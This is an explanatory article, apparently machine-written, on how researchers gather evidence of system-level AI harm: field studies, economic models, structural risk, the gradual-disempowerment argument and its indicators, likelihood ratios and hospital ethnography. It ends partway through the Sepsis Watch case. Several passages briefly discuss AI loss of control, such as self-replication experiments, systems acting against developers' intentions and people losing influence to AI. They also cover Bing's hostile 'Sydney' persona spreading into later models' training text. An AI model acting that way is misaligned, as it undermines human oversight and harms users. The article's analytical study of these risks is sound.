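# Evidence of System-Level AI Harm: Field Studies, Models and Scenarios

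## System-level AI harm and the two bodies of evidence about it

A system-level harm from artificial intelligence (AI) affects how an institution, a market or a society works, not only one person dealing with one AI system. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice harms that patient. If doctors across a country stop checking diagnoses because software usually gets them right, the harm is to the profession as a whole, even though each consultation may look fine. Claims of system-level harm cover jobs, courts, news, schools and governments. Some researchers look for evidence where people already use AI. Others use equations, simulations or written scenarios to work out what wide use of AI would lead to.

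Research on work has examples of both. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of Berkeley's Haas business school, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed on site two days a week between April and December 2025 and interviewed about forty people in engineering, product, design and operations. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, did not free up the employees' time. Counts reports for the school that they worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress.

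In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo uses a theoretical model that assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computing power, or "compute", can do all economically valuable work. As compute grows, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, though people may keep some inessential ones. Output then becomes linear in compute and labour, and wages settle at the cost of the compute that could reproduce a person's work. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid to people for work, converges to zero.

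A simplified version shows why. Let output be aQ + bL, where Q is the amount of compute, L is the amount of labour, and a and b are the output from one unit of each. Workers earn b each, so the labour share is bL / (aQ + bL). If the two terms start out equal, the share is one half. It falls to one eleventh, about 9 per cent, with ten times the compute, and to about 1 per cent with a hundred times. Pay per worker stays the same in this example, and the labour share falls because the output from compute grows.

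Neither work can replace the other, because an eight-month study of one company cannot show what is happening to national income, and Restrepo's result holds only if the assumption about AGI is true.

### Structural risk

Much of the second kind of work comes from researchers who study structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among many actors, without any single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, contrast this with the usual division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On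 one reading of the war's origins, this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as their builders intended. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test, which asks whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one person had been more careful or less malicious. If so, the cause is structural, and it makes more sense to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. Job losses can have a structural cause in this sense. When AI makes it cheaper to use machines than people, one employer who refuses to switch changes little, because competitors will switch anyway.

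*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition, limited to harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. It describes these structural risks as much harder for a developer to address, since they often call for new norms or institutions. Its strategy concentrates on misuse and on systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. Some of that technical work will also help with structural risks, but AI companies' safety teams probably won't supply most of the evidence about those risks for a long time.

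Existing pressures also shape the design of AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

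The crash also shows why structural risk and system-level harm need separate names. "Structural" describes where a risk comes from, and "system-level" describes where the harm occurs. The crash had partly structural causes, but the harm fell on one person. When a government uses AI to silence its press, the harm is system-level even though the cause is misuse.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper revised in 2025, sorts structural risks into three categories:

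- Antecedent structural causes are pressures that exist before the AI hazard and bring it on. A company that releases a model before testing it properly, because a rival is close behind, is one case.
- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithms of social media, which may have shifted what people want to read and how they vote.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each turn strengthens the next. Companies race to release products, states invest for the sake of security, and the state money makes the commercial race faster.

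Kilian concedes that the sorting is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction sets off others. The online post *clarifications about structural risk from ai* similarly warns that reserving the label for risks in which structural causes are especially important produces a category with vague boundaries. The categories are useful for asking where in the chain AI comes in, but they are not evidence that the chain exists. In discussing social media, for instance, Kilian relies heavily on what is "widely believed" about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election rather than on measurements.

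Such measurements are scarce because systemic harm is hard to prove in the usual way, by identifying the victim, the system and the fault. According to *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019), systemic effects are indirect and nobody can trace them to individual actions, while the benefits of AI are obvious. The difficulty is greatest for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation.

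### Sociotechnical research and its distrust of abstraction

Ye and Ranganathan's study belongs to a different tradition, sociotechnical research, which studies an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to the Tavistock Institute, a British research and consulting body founded after the Second World War. The owner of a coal mine had bought large machines that should have raised output per worker, but output was disappointing. By watching and interviewing the miners, the Tavistock researchers found that the old method had divided them into small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal. The miners' pride and rivalries depended on this arrangement, and the machines broke it up. Inspecting the machinery alone would not have revealed the problem. Chen and Metcalf therefore call the approach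 an "empirical method" and object to using "sociotechnical" as a synonym for "messy" or "ethical".

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of the tradition's disagreement with computer science. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. Researchers who wanted fair algorithms did the same, and defined fairness as a property of the box. Selbst and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because fairness is a property of courts and labour markets, not of the tools used in them.

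Selbst and colleagues call the failure to model the whole system the Framing Trap. They illustrate it with software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its designers may guarantee that the scores keep racial disparity below some limit, but judges treat the scores as advice and follow it unevenly. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, and a judge accepts every recommendation for one group but overrules half of them for the other. The court then detains 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, even though the tool's recommendations are still within the limit. A related mistake, the Portability Trap, is to use a tool built for one setting in another where its assumptions fail, which can happen even between court districts.

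The same complaint applies to economy-wide models. Restrepo's derivation leaves out trade unions, licensing rules and customers who insist on a human, any of which could slow or redirect what the equations describe. But leaving things out is the only way to reason about an economy that nobody can observe yet, and a critic still has to show that the missing piece would change the result. Field studies can also be hard to generalize, since what Ye and Ranganathan saw in a technology company may not happen in a hospital or a tax office.

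### Three layers of evaluation, and the thin one

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the sociotechnical argument into a scheme for testing. The scheme has three layers, each adding context. Capability evaluation examines the system and its parts. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens to the people who use the system. Systemic impact evaluation examines the society, economy or natural environment around it.

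In the case of misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods, and an experiment with users measures whether people believe them. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on factors such as how people share news and whether institutions check facts, which only a study of the wider system can capture. Some effects are too small to notice in a single encounter and show up only in the aggregate. Others occur only at scale. For example, if everyone drafts with the same few models, writing may grow more uniform even though each text is fine on its own.

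Weidinger and Rauh's group collected the existing evaluations of generative AI and found that most tested the capability layer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) later cited a similar finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations took account of human interaction and fewer than 10 per cent considered the broader context.

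That count is three years old, but newer work does not replace it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help adoption or the law requires them. But the survey covers only impacts that evaluators can assess without knowing where a model will be used. It excludes effects on inequality, trust and the concentration of authority, so it has no figure for the systemic layer.

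*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the science of AI's societal impact as still emerging. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit already call for assessments of systemic risk, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), they largely leave the method undefined.

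These counts cover evaluations of AI models and systems, so they would mostly exclude an economist's paper on wages or a sociologist's on newsrooms. They show a gap in what AI evaluators do, but journals in other disciplines may contain some of the missing knowledge.

### The types of evidence

Field evidence comes from AI in actual use and takes several forms. An ethnography is long, close observation of people in their own setting, usually with interviews. It can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about, but it is weak at showing how common they are. A case study reconstructs one event or organisation from records and testimony. The investigation of the Uber crash did this and overturned the obvious explanation.

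An audit is a systematic test of a deployed system's outputs or effects, often by outsiders. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, also require an audit to be structured and independent, to cover one specific system and to end in documented findings. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a system that a Latin American government uses to score 3.9 million children for welfare risk, and found that in practice the system detected poverty.

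Usage data are records of what people do with an AI system. They can cover millions of conversations, but companies hold most of the data, and the records do not show what users would have done without the system. Experiments with real users address this by comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not. AI developers run experiments of this kind, called uplift studies, to measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as a cyberattack.

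The other body of evidence has three main forms. An economic model is a set of equations that derives outcomes such as wages from stated assumptions. If the algebra is correct, the result follows from the assumptions, so disputes about models are mostly about their assumptions. A simulation runs many interacting agents (firms, voters, AI systems) on a computer to show what their rules produce together. It can handle feedback that is too complex for equations, but its results depend on the rules the programmer chose. A scenario is a written account of how events could unfold, with or without a probability. It can combine economics, politics and technology in one sequence, but a vivid story may seem more likely than it is.

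### Why fields accept different evidence

People disagree about whether any of this is good evidence. Health officials rely mainly on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, and on observational data from patients. These methods work because there are many patients, a drug can be given to some and not to others, and outcomes often appear within months or years. Monitoring then catches harms that trials miss. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give the example of a US database of adverse events that helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

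Economic officials use data too, but they also accept theory and forecasts. A finance ministry has no second, untreated economy to compare with its own, and it must set a budget before the year's figures exist. A forecast from a model with debatable assumptions is often the best information available when it has to decide. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use the failure rates of parts to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. Bengio and colleagues note that such structured methods are not yet widely used for AI.

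AI falls under all these traditions. A chatbot in a clinic can be tested in a trial, much as a treatment can, so a model or a scenario is a weak basis for claims about its effect on patients. No one can run a trial on the labour share of a whole economy, so requiring one would rule out claims about AI's effect on it before anyone had examined them. Much of the dispute over evidence-based AI policy starts from this mismatch between claims and standards of evidence. A reasonable rule is to ask for the strongest kind of evidence the claim permits, and to be less confident when even that is weak.

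### Four senses of "not yet visible"

People who warn of system-level harm often add that it is not yet visible. The phrase covers four different situations.

A harm may be present but unmeasured. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, and most have little or no public information on whether they are in use or how well they perform. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outside evaluators in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the findings came out only in 2026, without the country's name. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. The obstacles in cases like these are money, access and publication, and without them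 evaluators could find out within a year whether a system causes harm.

People may also have seen the harm locally without anyone adding it up. One late wage payment looks like a clerical error. By analysing tens of millions of payments under a rural employment scheme that relied on digital identity numbers, the Indian group LibTech could document delays and rejections and break them down by caste. Ye and Ranganathan's evidence is still local, from one company where employees lengthened their working day. If employees at thousands of firms are doing the same, each firm will see only its own part, and the total will stay unknown until someone collects comparable figures.

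A third possibility is that the harm has begun but is too small to detect. Suppose AI lowers a country's labour share by 0.1 percentage points a year, while the yearly figure also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With n yearly figures and independent variations, the standard error of the fitted trend is 0.5 × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))). For five years that is about 0.16 points a year, which is larger than the trend itself. The trend doesn't exceed twice its standard error, a common threshold for detection, until there are eleven yearly figures, and by then the share has fallen by a full point. Better statistics shorten the wait somewhat. Seeing no change in the first few years is therefore good evidence against a fast harm but weak evidence against a slow one.

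Finally, the harm may depend on AI that does not exist yet. Restrepo's model, in which labour's share of income vanishes, assumes machines that can do all economically valuable work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a future in which AI makes hidden nuclear forces easy to find, tempting states to strike first in a crisis, but they leave open how plausible this is. Surveys of present conditions cannot directly confirm or refute such claims, but researchers can test parts of them. Bengio and colleagues recommend this approach for loss of human control over AI, where experiments on abilities such as self-replication give early evidence about components of the outcome but not about the whole.

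Each sense implies a different prediction. "Present but unmeasured" implies that a competent audit would find the harm now, and "too small to detect" implies that a longer data series will show it. Someone who switches senses whenever the evidence fails to appear is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against.

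## Breaking a claim of harm into parts that evidence can test

The claim that AI is gradually taking power away from people may be true, but nobody can test it in that form. It combines statements about how institutions work today, what keeps them working that way, where the use of AI is heading and whether people could undo the result. These statements need different evidence. A wage survey could help test one of them, for example, and a comparison between governments could help test another. Judging the claim therefore starts with separating the statements and identifying what finding would count against each.

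The paper that introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" is a good one to practise on, because its premises are explicit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seeks power or escapes its developers. A version came out in July 2025 as *Position* (2025), a conference paper of the kind that argues for a view and need not report new data. The argument has six claims:

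1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
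4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps to the point where they cannot secure their own survival.

### Explicit and implicit influence

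The argument depends mainly on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. If a government crushes a protest, voters can punish it at the next election, which is explicit influence. Implicit influence comes from the government's need for soldiers who will obey, officials who will turn up for work, and a population healthy and educated enough to pay taxes. This need restrains dictators as well as elected leaders. If AI systems did the policing and AI companies' profits supplied most of the tax revenue, elections could go on under the same rules while the government had much less to lose by ignoring the public.

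Culture has a similar limit, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its own community tended to disappear too. If machines can also create, select and spread ideas, that limit weakens.

Implicit influence is hard to study because no economy has ever run without human work, so researchers have no such economy to compare with existing ones. The nearest comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is with rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. They take these states as evidence that a government becomes less answerable to people it depends on less. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because oil states also differ from other states in their history and neighbours, and even the richest still need human soldiers and clerks.

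### Feedback among economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which these systems check one another carry harmful influence just as well. Voters can regulate companies that stop serving people, and public opinion can turn against a government that overreaches. But companies also lobby governments and buy media outlets, governments set school curricula and decide which contracts courts will enforce, and cultural attitudes sway elections and can leave an industry short of recruits. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking.

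They add that a remedy in one system may shift the burden to another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI profits, people's incomes would be protected. But the government would no longer depend on its citizens for revenue, and they would depend on it for income, so economic leverage would shift from citizens to the state.

How much such feedback enlarges or reduces a loss depends on its strength and direction. Suppose each unit of influence that people lose over the economy causes them to lose *a* units over the state, and each unit lost over the state causes them to lose *b* more over the economy. An initial economic loss of one unit then becomes 1 + ab + (ab)² and so on, which totals 1 / (1 − ab) when ab is between −1 and 1. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, the total is 1.33 units. With both at 0.9, it is 5.3 units, and once ab reaches 1 the loss grows without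 limit. But voters who lose influence over the economy may respond by increasing their influence over the state, which makes *a* negative. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, the final loss is 0.8 units, less than the initial loss. The paper gives reasons to expect amplification but doesn't estimate its size, so its examples of feedback, even if all are correct, don't establish that the loss would grow without limit.

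### The argument link by link

Some of the six claims contain more than one link. The claim about systems needing people less, for instance, combines a trend (AI replaces people) with a causal claim (people who are not needed lose influence). Someone could accept the trend but reject the causal claim, since retired people do little paid work yet have plenty of political influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. A defender of the argument would answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that this dependence protects everyone's voting and property rights. Counting automated jobs can't settle this disagreement because it is about what sustains rights.

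| Link | Kind of claim | Support in the paper | Observable now? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people | Present | Data and general observation | Yes | Policies and products bear little relation to what people want |
| They do so largely because they need people's work and thought | Cause | Theory and history | Partly, by comparing states | Governments that live on oil money serve citizens as well as similar governments that live on taxes |
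| AI replaces people in work and decisions | Trend | Economic theory and current examples | Yes | AI improves for years while people keep the same share of work and decisions |
| People lose influence as institutions need them less | Cause | Argument, with oil states as a parallel | Only in early cases | Heavily automated agencies and firms respond to people as well as before |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively than people | Cause | Argument, with social media as a parallel | In some markets | Firms that hand decisions to AI do no more harm than similar firms that do not |
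| Lost influence in one system weakens influence in the others | Interaction | Historical examples and argument | Partly | Losses in one system regularly provoke effective correction from another |
| The losses add up to general disempowerment | Trend | Argument | No | Even where AI does most of the work, people can stop or change what they dislike |
| Nobody can undo the result | Irreversibility | Argument | No | Societies that delegated widely to AI take the authority back |

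Most of the data in the paper belongs to the first row. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that the labour share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. The series they cite for the labour share, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, begins only in 1950, at 63 per cent. It peaked at 65 per cent in 1970 and reached its lowest point, 57 per cent, in 2023. A narrower official measure, which leaves out government, non-profits and farming, fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). "Around 60 per cent" is a fair summary of the longer-run level, but calling the share "stable" was already something of an overstatement when the paper came out.

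A larger problem is that these figures establish only that people still do much of the paid work and buy most of the output. They don't show whether people get what they want from the economy or, if they do, whether their work is the reason.

The paper draws on theory for the causes. It cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on how states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers, and work on cultural evolution for the idea that harmful beliefs tend to die out with their hosts. For the trend, it cites economists who argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted.

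The paper describes one observed case of AI altering what spreads through a culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the persona entered the text that developers used to train later models. Models from other companies now adopt it after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The case supports the idea that some cultural patterns may spread because machines reproduce them easily, but it provides little evidence about whether such patterns will crowd out human ones.

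Only argument supports the links from general disempowerment onwards, which should limit anyone's confidence in them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, describes its authors as very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation that wants more people to work on the problem.

Irreversibility is the hardest part of a claim of harm to support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a failure to recover during the period observed does not establish that recovery is impossible. Showing permanence requires explaining why every realistic means of restoring people's influence would be gone. Researchers can look for early signs by studying organisations that tried to take work back from AI. If the staff who knew how to do the work have left and nobody has trained replacements, reversal is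 already difficult, though still far from impossible.

### Indicators of influence and indicators of use

Kulveit and colleagues also propose quantities to monitor. Some measure how much people use AI, which is easier to measure than how much influence people still have. One way to distinguish AI use from a loss of influence is to ask whether an outcome would change if people wanted something different. If it would, people still influence it, however much of the work AI does.

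One proposed indicator is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but it can misjudge how much control people have lost. If a board lets AI choose every supplier but can change the system's instructions at any time, the indicator would be high although the directors have lost little control. Another board might approve whatever its AI adviser recommends because no director can assess the advice. Its minutes would record human decisions, so the indicator would be low although the directors have lost most of their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in individual chats, suggests that teams of people and AI will displace unaided people before autonomous AI does. A count of decisions made by AI alone would miss the decisions those teams make.

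The rate at which directors overrule the AI is a somewhat better measure, but a low rate may just mean that the advice is good. It would help to know whether directors notice bad advice and what they lose by overruling the AI. The 80,000 Hours profile describes an imagined scenario in which boards go against their AI systems and their share prices collapse. Directors in that position would have little practical freedom to use their authority to overrule the AI.

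The paper's other economic indicators have similar gaps. Unsupervised spending by AI systems comes closer to measuring delegated power, provided someone also records who set the budget and who can withdraw it. The AI share of GDP, which the paper would track separately from labour and capital, doesn't show who owns the systems or who decides how to spend the proceeds. The labour share counts pay for work but omits savings, benefits and property, which are also sources of economic influence.

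For culture, the paper proposes measuring how much widely consumed content people make and how much AI makes. Limiting the measure to widely consumed content matters because AI's share of uploads can be far larger than its share of plays. PCWPlus reported in *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* (2026) that fully AI-generated tracks were more than half of new uploads to the music service Deezer on the busiest days of June 2026, but that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays. Deezer also estimates that up to 85 per cent of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 may have been fraudulent. If that upper figure still applied, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all plays.

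Deezer is itself partly responsible for the small audience. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and kept them out of its recommendations. People were steering culture here, which a count of AI-made songs would not show. Individual listeners have less control than this suggests, because they often don't know what they are hearing and so can't choose to favour human musicians. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data indicated that 57 per cent of people had some.

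Even a perfect measure of listening could miss a loss of human influence. If human musicians start writing to suit recommendation software, the human-made share could stay high while human influence falls. The paper's proposal to track relationships between people and AI companions also begins by measuring use. The number of people who have a companion matters less here than whether companions change what people believe or decide. Tests of AI persuasiveness measure an ability, which may or may not affect anyone outside the test.

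Kulveit and colleagues offer the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. It measures neither public influence nor AI use. Laws grew complex well before AI, often because lobbyists or legislators wanted exceptions, and AI may help citizens read them. Legislation could therefore become more complex while public influence falls, stays the same or rises. A more direct test of understanding would be to give people a bill, with whatever help they normally have, and see whether they can predict its effects.

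One political indicator does measure influence directly, which is how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms change outcomes. It is also the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to work out what the government would have done if the vote had gone the other way. The paper lists the general difficulty as an open research question: how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

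### The likelihood ratio

Once a link is specific enough to test, the likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change anyone's mind. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an analyst gives a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that AI is already lowering workers' share of US income. That share then falls to a record low. The analyst judges that a record low had an 80 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two chances (0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33) gives new odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

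The figure of 60 per cent is high because the share was falling long before generative AI, so a new low would be unsurprising with or without any effect from AI. The narrower official measure dropped from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that the latest fall behaves much like earlier ones.

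Experts disagree about why workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low. S&P Global (2026) describes technological change, and AI in particular, as a leading contributor since the pandemic. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate AI, as Roytburg reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026). The economist Joel Prakken argues that the share has not declined since ChatGPT's release if one corrects for the recent surge in customs duties. The record low is compatible with all three views, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

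A more informative finding would be that the labour share fell faster in industries that adopted AI early than in similar industries that did not. Suppose the analyst gives this pattern a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and 15 per cent if it is false. The ratio is 4, so finding the pattern would raise the probability of the claim from the original 20 per cent to 50 per cent. If a proper search does not find it, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and the probability falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

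If a finding is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the finding is. Much of what people cite for and against gradual disempowerment has this problem. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, where people cannot meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, where they stay prosperous but lose their share of influence. They expect strong growth and apparent prosperity in the relative version. The 80,000 Hours profile likewise predicts that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI will benefit. People who think AI will be good for everyone predict the same things, so rising output and satisfied customers are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

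The likelihood ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A record low in the labour share might have a ratio of 0.8 / 0.05, or 16, and look like powerful evidence if the rival explanation is that the share never moves, but it is weak evidence if the rival is that an old decline is continuing. Anyone who presents a trend as proof of harm from AI should compare it with the most plausible rival explanation and say which one they chose.

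### Proving one link, refuting one link

A common mistake is to show that one easy link in a causal chain holds and then claim that the whole chain does. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a spiral in which misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces misaligned economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence, it states that social media algorithms have already proved able to radicalise politics, shift elections and erode trust in institutions, and cites one work from 2014. Even if later research confirmed all of this, it would support only the step from algorithms to culture and politics. The steps through regulation and back to AI adoption would still need their own evidence. A chain of five necessary links, each with an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, has only about a 33 per cent chance of holding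 as a whole.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute one link in a pathway and reject the whole hypothesis, although other pathways lead to the same harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a short pathway in which AI with general abilities displaces human labour, and people who cannot afford to live lose their autonomy. A generous state income would block that pathway, but Kulveit and colleagues expect dependence on the state to become a problem in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but an assessor must check the alternatives before drawing conclusions about the total risk. If two independent pathways each have a 30 per cent chance of leading to the harm, the combined chance is 51 per cent, and closing one reduces it to 30 per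 cent.

Critics would do better to challenge a step that most of the routes share, in this case the claim that people lose influence once institutions stop needing their work. If votes, courts and property rights can protect people's influence even when institutions don't need their work, AI could take over most jobs, write most songs and draft most laws without disempowering anyone.

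## Using ethnography and case studies

Whether people still influence an institution that uses AI depends partly on behaviour that leaves few records. A nurse may ignore an alert, or a clerk with a long queue may approve a draft without reading it. Ethnographers observe such behaviour by spending weeks or months with the people concerned, while case-study researchers usually have to reconstruct it afterwards.

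### How an ethnographer studies AI in use

Ethnographers usually choose a site for what they can learn there, not because it is typical. For example, a researcher might choose a hospital that is about to install a new tool in order to watch the work before and after. MIT Better World's *At MIT Sloan, examining how AI is and isn't improving health care* describes how the ethnographer Kate Kellogg embeds herself in large hospital systems, such as Duke Health and NYU Langone, to observe teams as they build and introduce AI. This requires the organisation's permission, so staff may take the researcher for an inspector, and organisations that expect to look bad can refuse.

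Generative AI use is harder for ethnographers to observe because much of it is private. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, note that employees often use chatbots without permission and hide it for fear of seeming lazy or incompetent. The researchers therefore met participants outside the workplace, in what they call a studio. Over seven months, eight Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris, who also had internships or research jobs, brought in their chat logs and discussed them. This produced 30 hours of recorded meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of notes and more than 600 conversations with language models. These meetings reveal use that an observer in the office would miss, but paid volunteers at an elite university may not use chatbots as other employees do.

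*I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses and a medication system in two hospitals, combined shadow and non-shadow observation. The researcher follows one person's work closely in shadow observation, and watches the whole ward in non-shadow observation to learn what is normal there. Good field notes keep events separate from interpretations. For *Pain Management in People With Dementia Living in Nursing Homes*, a researcher spent 182 hours in the field over 29 days and recorded events separately from her thoughts about them. She wore her own clothes so that residents would not mistake her for a nurse.

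Researchers use interviews to learn why people act as they do, which they cannot learn by watching. Most interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher has a list of topics but lets the conversation wander. Comparing the answers with the field notes is often the most useful part, because it can show where actual practice differs from the official rule. For example, a manager may say that staff check every AI draft, when the researcher has watched staff approve twenty in a row without reading them.

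The researcher then codes the material by attaching short labels to passages in the notes and transcripts, such as "hides use from manager", and grouping the labels into categories. In grounded theory, a common version of this method, the categories come from the material rather than from a theory chosen beforehand. Alcaras and Ricci's group began with the recorded discussions, then tested the ideas from them against the logs and notes. They also gave participants drafts to dispute. They concluded, among other things, that a chatbot creates work of its own, since users must break a task into pieces it can process and then check and correct the results.

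Researchers guard against seeing only what they expect mainly by looking for cases that do not fit their explanation. Suppose ten clerks stop checking AI drafts within a month, and the researcher puts this down to time pressure. An eleventh clerk has the same workload but still checks every draft. This clerk once took the blame for an error, so accountability seems to matter as well as time. The researcher revises the explanation and looks for more exceptions. Fieldwork usually ends at saturation, the point when new visits stop adding anything, but deciding when that has happened is a judgement that a tired researcher may make too early.

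### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, is one of the fullest field studies of AI in a hospital, though it was published before generative AI reached most workplaces. It examines Sepsis Watch, a tool in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and no single test confirms it. The tool uses a model trained on past patients' records to estimate each patient's risk. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the risk scores on an iPad and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat.

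The research lasted two years, according to Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. The development team's account, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), reports that the anthropological fieldwork consisted of 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than thirty hours of observation. The fieldwork began before the tool was in routine use, so Elish could also record what people expected of it.

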